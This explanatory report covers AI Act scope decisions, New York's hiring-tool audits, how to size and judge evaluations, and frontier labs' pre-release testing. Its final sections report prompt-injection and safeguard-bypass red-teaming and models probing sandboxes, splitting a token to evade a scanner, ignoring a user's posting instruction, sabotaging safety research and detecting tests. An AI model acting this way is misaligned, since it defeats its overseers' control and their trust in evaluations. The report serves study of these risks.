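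The researchers chose the systems themselves, so the percentages don't describe the whole market. They also did their work before the legislators had agreed on the four conditions. The Commission's guidelines would now settle some of these cases, because they give examples of what is and isn't covered for each use on the list. But a developer whose product falls between two examples still has to decide whether the rule applies, and it is much cheaper for the developer to decide that it doesn't.

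### New York's hiring law

The EU's rules for high-risk systems have not started to apply, so nobody can yet measure how developers classify their products under them. The best evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which leaves a similar decision to employers. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". To count as one, a tool must use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex and race within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

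The city's rules interpret "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. If an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 30% and the interview 40%, the law doesn't apply. If another employer uses the same software but reverses the weights, the law applies. Outsiders can't see the weights, and many employers probably never set any.

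In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look up 391 employers and record what a job applicant could find. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers published no audit, but that doesn't show they broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided, correctly or not, that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Calculating a compliance rate would mean dividing the 18 employers that published audits by the number that use covered tools, which nobody knows. The rate would be under 5% if all 391 employers used them and 100% if only those 18 did.

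The published audits may not be typical either. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. This ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and US employment practice often treats a value below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may in fact select groups at similar rates, but an employer that receives a bad result can also decide that the rule never applied to its tool. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion could explain the high ratios.

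Interviews support the same conclusion. Lara Groves and colleagues spoke to 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that most companies considered their tools exempt after industry lobbying had narrowed the definition. The sample is too small to establish how common this was, but it included people with direct experience of the audits.

The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, 75% of the calls did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, which they could not confirm because they faced much the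 same problem as the students.

The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because an employer that considers its tool exempt has no duty to tell applicants about it.

### Is a narrow scope worth it?

There are good reasons to exempt many systems. The European Commission says that a short list of uses keeps the rules proportionate and spares most AI systems in these fields unnecessary burdens. A program that schedules interviews hardly needs a quality management system and a file kept for ten years. Without exemptions, authorities with few staff would also have to supervise thousands of harmless products and might pay less attention to the dangerous ones.

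However, this is an argument for narrow rules. It doesn't justify vague rules or letting companies apply rules without outside scrutiny. A developer that wrongly treats a harmless tool as high-risk bears the burden of that mistake, but when it wrongly exempts a harmful tool, most of the harm falls on applicants. Developers therefore have a reason to choose the exemption in doubtful cases, especially if they think an inspection is unlikely.

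Requiring prior approval for every exemption would remove that discretion, but it would be slow and need many more officials. Cheaper remedies would make the rules clearer and violations easier to see. Wright and colleagues recommend defining the scope by what a tool is for, not by how much weight an employer gives it. The EU already largely does this. The Comptroller urged the city to look for violations itself instead of waiting for complaints.

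The EU's register should also prevent part of New York's problem, because authorities will at least be able to pick exempted systems from it to check. The European Commission encourages buyers to consult it too. The register would be more useful if developers again had to publish a short summary of their reasons, which they already have to write for the internal assessment. It still won't include products whose developers decided that the use wasn't on the list of high-risk uses. For hiring, a city or country could fill that gap by requiring larger employers to state publicly whether they use software to assess applicants, even if they believe the law doesn't cover it.

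## What separates a minimal evaluation from a thorough one?

Developers who accept that the rules apply to their product still decide how thoroughly to test it. In a minimal evaluation, they run the system once on data they already have, report the average accuracy and check that the documents are complete. In a thorough one, they measure more than average accuracy and include enough cases to draw conclusions about each group of people. They also test the same task repeatedly and in different forms, and observe the finished product in use.

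### An emotion recognition system, assessed twice

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) assesses software that reads emotions from faces. The software is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a visitor watches a film about a riot while a webcam photographs their face. It classifies each picture as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics under the EU AI Act, so without harmonised standards such a system would need to be assessed by a notified body, and the paper's assessment had no legal effect. The criteria came from the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS that covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability,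 safety and security, and data protection.

The same researchers, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, had already assessed the system in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), using only the original developers' articles, published results and code repository. They judged that the software performed "well enough" within its scope, though its documentation was incomplete and it lacked robustness tests. It failed on fairness because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how.

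For the second assessment, the researchers rebuilt the original model so that they could run and change it. Its accuracy was 53.88%, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four emotions, so the model had clearly learned something. But its average confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to the emotion it chose, was about 27%, close to the 25% that a model with no preference would assign to each emotion.

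Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, led to the same conclusion. It is calculated as −Σ *p* ln *p* over the four emotions, and ranges from 0 if the model is certain to ln 4, or about 1.386, if it gives all four the same probability. The measured value was 1.38. For a typical picture, the model gave its chosen emotion a probability of about 27% and the other three about 24% each.

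Autischer and colleagues conclude that nobody could depend on such a model, but some of its apparent doubt may come from converting its outputs into probabilities. Their training method rewards the model for getting the proportions between its four outputs right, regardless of how large the outputs are. Such outputs aren't probabilities, and converting them can produce nearly equal values even when the output for one emotion is clearly the largest. Either way, the confidence scores were useless for purposes such as discarding doubtful readings, and the accuracy figure didn't show this.

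The researchers then built a larger model and added a third collection of pictures. The new model reached 68.19% accuracy, above the 60% minimum. Average confidence rose to 78.7% and entropy fell to 0.53. They concluded that the system now met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the test pictures changed along with the model. The new model's confidence implies that it should be right on about 79% of the pictures, but it is right on only 68%, so it is now overconfident, whereas the old model was underconfident. An assessor who asks only for higher confidence may therefore get a model that is more certain of its wrong answers. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes calibration, the match between confidence and performance, among the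 tests it derives from the Act.

### What the assessors were free to choose

The Fraunhofer catalogue sets no numerical minimums because Poretschkin and colleagues wanted it to work for every kind of AI application, and a figure that suits one would be too lenient or too strict for another. Assessors choose their own metrics and target values and must justify them. Missing a target doesn't automatically mean failing the assessment.

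One such choice was the 60% threshold, which the paper does not explain. The new model would have failed at 70%. Autischer and colleagues also had to decide how much accuracy could differ between groups. The model was right on nearly 70% of white faces and 62% of African-American ones, and they called the gap of 7.85 percentage points acceptable without naming a limit. The group labels came from another AI program because the original pictures had none, so any mistakes in those labels also affect the comparison.

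For people over 70, accuracy was only 45.61%, well below the minimum for the system as a whole and more than 22 points below the result for younger people. The researchers accepted this because they could find no more pictures of people that age and because older people weren't the installation's main audience, but they said the problem would need solving before the system was used elsewhere. Accuracy on very blurred pictures was also below the minimum, at 54.89%. The researchers accepted this too, since whoever runs the installation can keep the camera in focus.

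The assessors left out four of the catalogue's six dimensions. In 2025 they had rated transparency as low-risk, along with safety and security, and the catalogue allows assessors to skip low-risk dimensions. They skipped data protection, as well as autonomy and control, for lack of time, even though both had the same medium risk rating as the two dimensions they examined. The omission of data protection is striking because the system points a webcam at visitors.

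The researchers wanted to study the procedure, not sell a product, and they reported these decisions openly. A company under pressure to launch could make the same decisions, and buyers would probably never learn of them.

### Which figure, and how high?

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough. The developer selects the metrics, decides how to weigh them against each other, picks the test data and the method for estimating uncertainty, and sets the threshold.

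Their example is an app that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and is advertised as 99.8% accurate. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 users have a melanoma. An app that labels every mole harmless is right for the other 9,980, so it is 99.8% accurate but finds no melanomas. Another app finds 18 of the 20 melanomas but also raises 500 false alarms. It is only 95% accurate, yet far more useful. *Recall*, the share of real cases that the system finds, is 0% for the first app and 90% for the second. The second app's weakness is its low *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct. Only 18 of its 518 alarms are real, or 3.5%.

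Someone must then decide how many false alarms are worth one more detected cancer, and statistics can't settle that. A combined score such as the F-score, which merges precision and recall into one number, has an answer built in that readers can't easily see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see advantages in reporting the metrics separately.

The right threshold depends on what the system replaces. If the app takes over a dermatologist's regular check-ups of high-risk patients, it should perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower threshold may be enough. Evaluators also have to decide, for example, whether to compare the system with the average expert or the best one. The paper concludes that no uniform threshold can work for all high-risk uses. That is convincing, but a minimum sample size could be uniform, because showing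 that an error rate is below 5% takes as many cases for moles as for job applications.

Developers can also improve a score by choosing which cases to count. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister into 21 topics. Yorke tried eight reasonable set-ups, which differed, for example, in the instructions and the format of the answer. Accuracy, measured against human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different topics depending on the set-up. When Yorke kept only the questions that received the same topic in all eight set-ups, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, with no change to its answers. A developer could defend such a filter as removing ambiguous cases, and some of the questions are ambiguous, but users will give the product ambiguous cases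 too.

### How many tests are enough?

Testers often report that a system passed every test, but how much this proves depends on the number of tests. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a system passes all 300 tests, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%, and with 3,000 tests, under 0.1%.

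| Tests without a failure | Failure rate the result supports | Chance that a system failing 1% of the time gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Under 10% | 74% |
| 100 | Under 3% | 37% |
| 300 | Under 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | Under 0.1% | Practically zero |

Each failure increases the number of tests required. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n* with one failure and about 6.3/*n* with two, so a developer that wants to claim a rate under 1% needs roughly 470 or 630 tests. If it fixes the fault and wants to claim a clean result, it needs 300 new tests, because it has now adjusted the system to the original 300.

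The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the product will meet, so a large number of tests can be misleading. Autischer and colleagues expanded 23,630 original pictures to 259,930 by adding versions with darker lighting, noise, simulated headscarves and other changes. The altered copies help in training and show whether such changes cause errors, but they contain no new faces, so they add little evidence about how the model will handle the next visitor. Medical data pose a similar problem when some of a patient's images are in the training data and others are in the test data. The score may then be a poor guide to how the model will perform on new patients.

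For a system that makes some errors, the usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error of its accuracy, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is now the accuracy and *n* the number of test cases. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error. At 68% accuracy, the margin is about 9 percentage points with 100 pictures, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

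Testing subgroups multiplies these numbers because each subgroup needs its own sample. A model scores 45.61% if it is right on 26 of 57 pictures. If the group over 70 was that small, the model's true accuracy on it could be anywhere from about 33% to 58%. Even the top of that range is below the 60% minimum, so a sample this small would be enough to show a problem here, though not to show that a group is doing well.

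A tester needs about 930 pictures of a group to measure accuracy for that group to within 3 percentage points. The emotion recognition study used five age groups, three racial categories and two sexes. Measuring accuracy that precisely for all 30 combinations would take about 28,000 pictures, more than the study had for training and testing together. Measuring the difference between two groups to within 3 points takes about 1,860 pictures of each, because both results are uncertain.

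Random sampling is also a poor way to find members of rare groups. If 1% of job applicants belong to a group, a developer would have to draw about 93,000 applications to get 930 from that group, so the developer should look for those applications specifically. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe *bootstrapping*, in which testers draw many new samples from the same test data and see how much the score varies. This estimates uncertainty well, but it can't add people who are missing from the data.

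At the usual 5% significance level, testers who check 30 groups should also expect one or two to look worse by chance. They can retest those groups on new data before deciding whether the problem is real.

### One try and repeated tries

A system that answers correctly once may not do so again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task that differ in details like names or layout. Every model tried each question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would get all four versions right four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

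The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be correct. Small differences between models also grew. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual results are better because errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and got 97.5% of questions right four times in a row, so repeating a question revealed almost nothing new about this model. Its score fell to 92.4% when it also had to answer all four versions of a question correctly. Less consistent models lost points both when questions were repeated and when they had to answer every version. Across all 18 models,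 about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

These error rates don't predict everyday performance, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed. The benchmark also shows that a perfect score on a small test proves little. Most of the models solved all 136 families at least once, but with so few families, the 95% interval for that 100% extends down to 97.3%.

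A company whose hiring tool uses a language model should submit the same application several times, then again with its sections reordered or a job title replaced by a synonym. If the applicant's rank changes a lot, the tool is unreliable even if its average accuracy is good. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't fully fix the problem. Yorke used that mode and ran an identical set-up five times, and 5.42% of the questions still changed topic at least once.

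### Which kinds of evidence count for more

The kinds of evidence below are in order of how much they reveal about a product's performance in use, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | The developer considered the main risks, and the file has no obvious gaps or contradictions | Whether the tests were good, or took place as described |
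| Process audit | Staff follow the written procedures, and the tested version is the one on sale | How well the product works |
| Test on stored data | Average accuracy, calibration and, with enough cases, results for each group | Performance on cases unlike the data, and what users do with the output |
| Stress test or search for weaknesses | Particular ways in which the system fails | How often these failures happen in use |
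| Test of the whole product in realistic conditions | Faults that come from cameras, lighting or the surrounding software | How people behave once they are used to the product |
| Field trial | Results with real users and real consequences | Rare failures, unless the trial is very large, and results in other places or after an update |

According to Poretschkin and colleagues, an assessment gives more assurance if an independent expert runs new tests instead of relying on the developer's results.

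Buscemi and colleagues would object to a single ranking, because they regard controls, which examine documents, procedures and safeguards, as complementary to tests, which measure what a system does. They are right that a test can't always replace an audit. Only an audit can show, for example, whether a company has a working procedure for noticing that its product has got worse. But a declaration that a product is accurate and robust is mainly a claim about how it behaves, so tests are better evidence for it.

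All seven checks for human oversight on their own list are controls, such as confirming that an operator can override the system. A hiring tool could pass them even if recruiters accepted every ranking without thinking. To find out whether recruiters do this, the developer could insert obvious errors into some rankings and count how many they notice. It should also test which cases reach a human reviewer. In all eight set-ups, Yorke sent an answer for review if its score was below 0.99. This rule selected 41.0% of the answers in one set-up and 0.9% in another, perhaps partly because the score in the second was taken before the final answer.

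A search for weaknesses can uncover faults that an accuracy figure does not reveal. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a program that recognised ships in photographs. An analysis of which parts of the pictures influenced it showed that it relied mostly on the waves. Such a program may do well on stored pictures of ships at sea and fail on a ship in dry dock. The remedy was to retrain it on pictures with more varied waves.

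Tests on stored data also can't show what happens when the developer installs a model in a product. The Fraunhofer catalogue therefore calls for extensive tests in real conditions, covering all regular situations if possible. For a machine that sorts apples, this means every combination of colour, variety and size. The emotion recognition study reports results on stored and altered pictures but no trial with visitors in front of the screen. Accuracy would have been hard to measure even in such a trial, because a visitor's face doesn't show for certain what the visitor feels. The labels on the stored pictures are uncertain for the same reason.

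A field trial can estimate how many of the applicants a hiring tool ranks low would have been suitable. Employers don't learn this from ordinary use because they rarely interview those applicants. In a trial, recruiters could interview a random sample of them without seeing their ranks. If they interviewed 300 and found nobody suitable, the employer could be fairly confident that the tool wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of the people it ranks low. At half an hour each, the interviews would take 150 hours, about four weeks of one recruiter's time.

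## What do developers of general-purpose models test before release?

Developers can't test everything people will do with a general-purpose model, because it has no single intended use. The leading companies therefore pick a few ways a model could do serious harm and test for those in depth, mostly with their own staff and by methods they choose. Other companies test less or publish less, and outsiders often can't tell which.

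Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes pre-release testing at a company that does a lot of it. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company released version 5.2 in November, again in two forms.

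### Choosing the risks

The company bases its testing on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, and on a second document that covers its duties under Californian and EU rules. The two documents define thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger precautions.

| Risk | Threshold | Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Treated as reached, to be cautious |
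| New chemical and biological weapons | It can stand in for the few experts whom such a project needs | Not reached |
| Automated AI research | It can replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or it dramatically speeds up progress | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | It can run whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack | Not reached, but closer than before |
| Manipulation | It has strong persuasive effects, including on whether people come to trust it | Inconclusive |

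The company has to decide which tests are relevant to these thresholds and how to interpret the results, because none of the thresholds is a test score. It also assesses misalignment, the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. In August 2026, after incidents during cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low".

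Separate tests cover more ordinary harms, in areas such as self-harm, child safety, election integrity and political bias. One set of plainly harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time without any added instructions, and 99.53% of the time with the instructions it receives in Anthropic's chat app. A company that builds its own product on the model starts from the lower figure and would have to write and test its own instructions.

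### Getting the model to do its best

For some of the dangerous subjects, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had not been trained to refuse. This version came from an earlier stage of training than the model on sale, still refused occasionally, and probably had worse scientific judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that these limitations somewhat lower its confidence in the results.

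Test results also depend on the time and tools a model is given. In one task, Mythos 5.1 received measurements for a set of RNA sequences and had to predict the values for others, then design new sequences that would score highly. It had two hours of computing, a graphics processor and eight attempts. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field since 2018. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of these people at prediction and above the 75th at design. It did better when the testers gave it reports from eight earlier attempts and up to 24 hours.

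Prompting a model to keep trying can raise its score. ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome, awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack. The model averaged 11.80 when it could stop at any time and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to continue. A developer that wanted a reassuringly low score could leave out these prompts, and few readers would notice.

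Automated tests like these are easy to repeat for each new version, but they no longer help with decisions once nearly every new model scores above the threshold. The developer then has to rely on people's judgement. On a set of illustrated virology questions, the model scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221. It built a working attack on an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. The company did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability, since recent models had already beaten the best human results.

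### Red teams and trials with people

To test whether the model could help with weapons, the company asked specialists to plan an attack using it and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model's information would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The value of the help remains quite uncertain because there were so few raters and they disagreed so widely. The reviewers' comments are more useful than the scores, since the reviewers found dose figures that turned out to be guesses and errors of scale that only users with relevant knowledge were likely to catch.

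A further exercise paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from teams with specialists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

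That is only their opinion, because all the teams had the model. Measuring the help directly would require comparison teams without the model, ideally chosen at random. The exercise for version 5.2 seems to have the same weakness. It is quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews most major system cards. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with an earlier model. Such an estimate costs much less than a second group of biologists, but it is much weaker evidence.

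### Attacking the safeguards

If a model has dangerous abilities, its safety depends on whether its safeguards work. In Fable 5.1, one program screens all traffic for signs of cyberattacks and passes suspicious exchanges to a second, which decides whether to block them. Blocked requests usually go to an older, weaker model.

Anthropic hired outside firms to try to get around the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers succeeded by splitting the job into requests that each looked innocent, which left the safeguards little to catch, and having a less capable model put most of the pieces together. The company expects that weaker models could get comparable results on their own.

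Tests for *prompt injection* show how strongly a result can depend on the tester. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in an email or web page, and a model working for somebody else reads and follows it.

| Attacker | Result against Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed collection of 1,804 known attacks | 1.0% chance of success within 15 attempts |
| Program that learns from its failures, on 40 coding tasks | 9.26% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success on 31 tasks |
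| Stronger version of that program, on the same tasks | 56.87% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success on 38 tasks |
| The stronger version, with an extra detector switched on | 12.80% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success on 36 tasks |

A company that ran only the first test could truthfully have reported a success rate of 1%. The attacks in the last two tests were harsher than most real attacks would be, because the attacking program had practised on the same tasks and had 200 attempts at each. But a determined criminal can also practise, at least on similar tasks.

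These tests also revealed a fault that testing the new model alone would have missed. In the third test, every successful attack was against the older model, which had taken over blocked requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against cyberattacks had thus exposed users to prompt injection by passing their work to a more vulnerable model.

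### From test results to a decision

Several of the model's scores on the biological tests were above the marks Anthropic had set for "notable" ability. Anthropic still decided that the model had not reached the threshold for new weapons, mainly because the red teams found that it offered few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and misread literature. For AI research, the strongest reason was that Anthropic's own staff, who had used the model daily, did not think it could replace them. METR, a non-profit evaluator that had access to the model for ten business days, also suspected that it could not fully automate such research.

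This way of deciding is defensible, since a set of short tests can miss strengths and weaknesses that show up in months of work, but it is hard to check. Mowshowitz complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", and he wants to know what score would have crossed the biological threshold. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, including the one on biology. But he disputes the decision that version 5.2 had not reached the threshold for AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. In September the company had treated a sustained doubling as the sign to look for.

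In the manipulation test, the helpful-only model planned and ran simulated influence campaigns. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that the company associates with its higher threshold. The company called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, and the finished model refused the tasks, but the company released the model before a better test existed. A pharmaceutical company with an inconclusive safety trial would normally have to run another one before selling the drug.

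Problems found during training don't necessarily stop a release either. Some of Mythos 5.1's training exercises accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords and other credentials, and it then did similar things in other exercises. The company removed the faulty exercises from future training runs, but this model had already learned from them. In later tests it tried to reach things outside its permitted environment less often than Mythos 5 did, which may be why the company considered the problem acceptable.

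### Who can stop a release?

At the leading companies, senior management appears to make the final decision on release. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index found it unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and another employee, the "Responsible Scaling Officer".

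Executives sometimes hold a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had grown so much, and instead offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. That decision was voluntary. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

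A government can also intervene, though in the best-known case it did so after release. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then shut down both models for all users, as described in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula.

### How much do other developers do?

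The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. For "risk assessment", the experts considered whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, how hard it tries to elicit those abilities, and whether it runs trials with people. They also considered whether outsiders test the models, review the company's evaluations, or earn rewards for finding faults.

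| Company | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− |
| Z.ai | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, chose the indicators, and some of them reward companies for agreeing or cooperating with it. In the section on information sharing, for example, companies can gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. These items do not count towards the risk assessment grade, but disclosure affects that grade too, because the experts worked from published documents and survey answers. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral and DeepSeek, did not return the survey. An F may therefore mean that a company hardly tests its models or that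 it does not disclose its tests.

The order of the companies is more believable than their exact grades, because it roughly matches what they publish. Even the top three differ widely. In an earlier commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's brief overview, which mentioned several tests for Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results. In *GPT 5.5*, he made a milder complaint about OpenAI's card for that model, calling it "stingy". A card's length is a poor measure of testing, but readers can't give a company credit for results it withholds.

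Products built on these models come with much less information. The AI Agent Index examined 30 well-known agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or filling in forms. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises what the researchers found in public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025:

- Four agents had a system card of their own.
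- For 25, the developer published no results from internal safety tests.
- For 23, there were no data from outside testers.

Many developers rely on the system card for the model underneath. But an agent also has tools, a memory and permission to act, and Fable 5.1's fallback shows that a fault can come from how the parts fit together. Thirteen of the agents worked with a very high degree of independence, but developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them. Web browsers that act for the user did worst, with 64% of the safety information missing. As with the Safety Index, the figures count what developers disclosed, and some developers surely run tests they never publish.

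### How far can readers trust a system card?

Simula compared the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on private test software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use.

Simula's more serious criticism is that the card presented unfavourable findings under a reassuring headline, so someone who read only the summary would have got too favourable an impression. The card included a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to study its behaviour. It also showed that the model had become worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about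 self-harm. Simula saw a similar pattern in OpenAI's documents, and credited Anthropic with telling readers more than its competitors did about how models compare and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

Cards also contain honest mistakes. Two days after publication, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already had a list of corrections, most of them trivial. The September card corrects a more important mistake in earlier cards, where some results labelled "without thinking" came from models that had reasoned before answering, because a default setting had changed. Gray Swan, the outside firm that ran those tests, found the error. A reader without access to the settings could hardly have spotted it.

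In an unusual check for the September card, Anthropic gave another of its models, Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to look for misrepresentations in the draft section on alignment. The review found the draft accurate but listed omissions, including two further incidents of concern that outside partners had observed. Anthropic replied that it needed the partners' permission to describe these incidents and that they were less worrying than the one it had reported. A review by the developer's own model is still first-party work, but this one revealed gaps that readers would not otherwise have known about.

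More specific reporting rules would help. Under STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, developers would disclose what they test, how they run the tests and how the results inform their decisions. The September card does well on the first two. It gives the number of attempts, the time limits and the human scores for the RNA task, and omits only the sequences, which would otherwise end up in training data. It is weaker on the third, because it explains in words why the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons but not what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. The same scores could therefore support either decision, and a reader cannot show that the company chose wrongly.

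### What extensive testing missed

In 2026 OpenAI began limited internal use of a model that could work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model had been through the company's usual evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened during this internal use.

In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but results for the public contest it was working on were supposed to be posted on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

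Another time, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, but a scanner blocked its command because it contained an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote in its comments that this was meant to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that approved actions one at a time would have trouble catching this. The behaviour had never had a chance to appear in tests written for models that stop after a few minutes.

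Tests miss other faults because they are rare. An outside partner of Anthropic saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials, so a much smaller test would probably have missed it. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing unnoticed. Anthropic rated the incident as minor but acknowledged that outsiders, rather than its own evaluations, had caught both this and the more serious cybersecurity incidents.

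If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, more runs would not solve the problem. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had already warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

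A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave better because of it. It might suspect a test in 96% of cases and still act as it would have without the suspicion. But the developer then has very few cases without suspicion for comparison, and can't easily rule out that the suspicion improved the model's behaviour. Carmakers learned from the diesel scandal how much a product's behaviour can change under test conditions, though in that case engineers had programmed the change deliberately and could be made to explain it.

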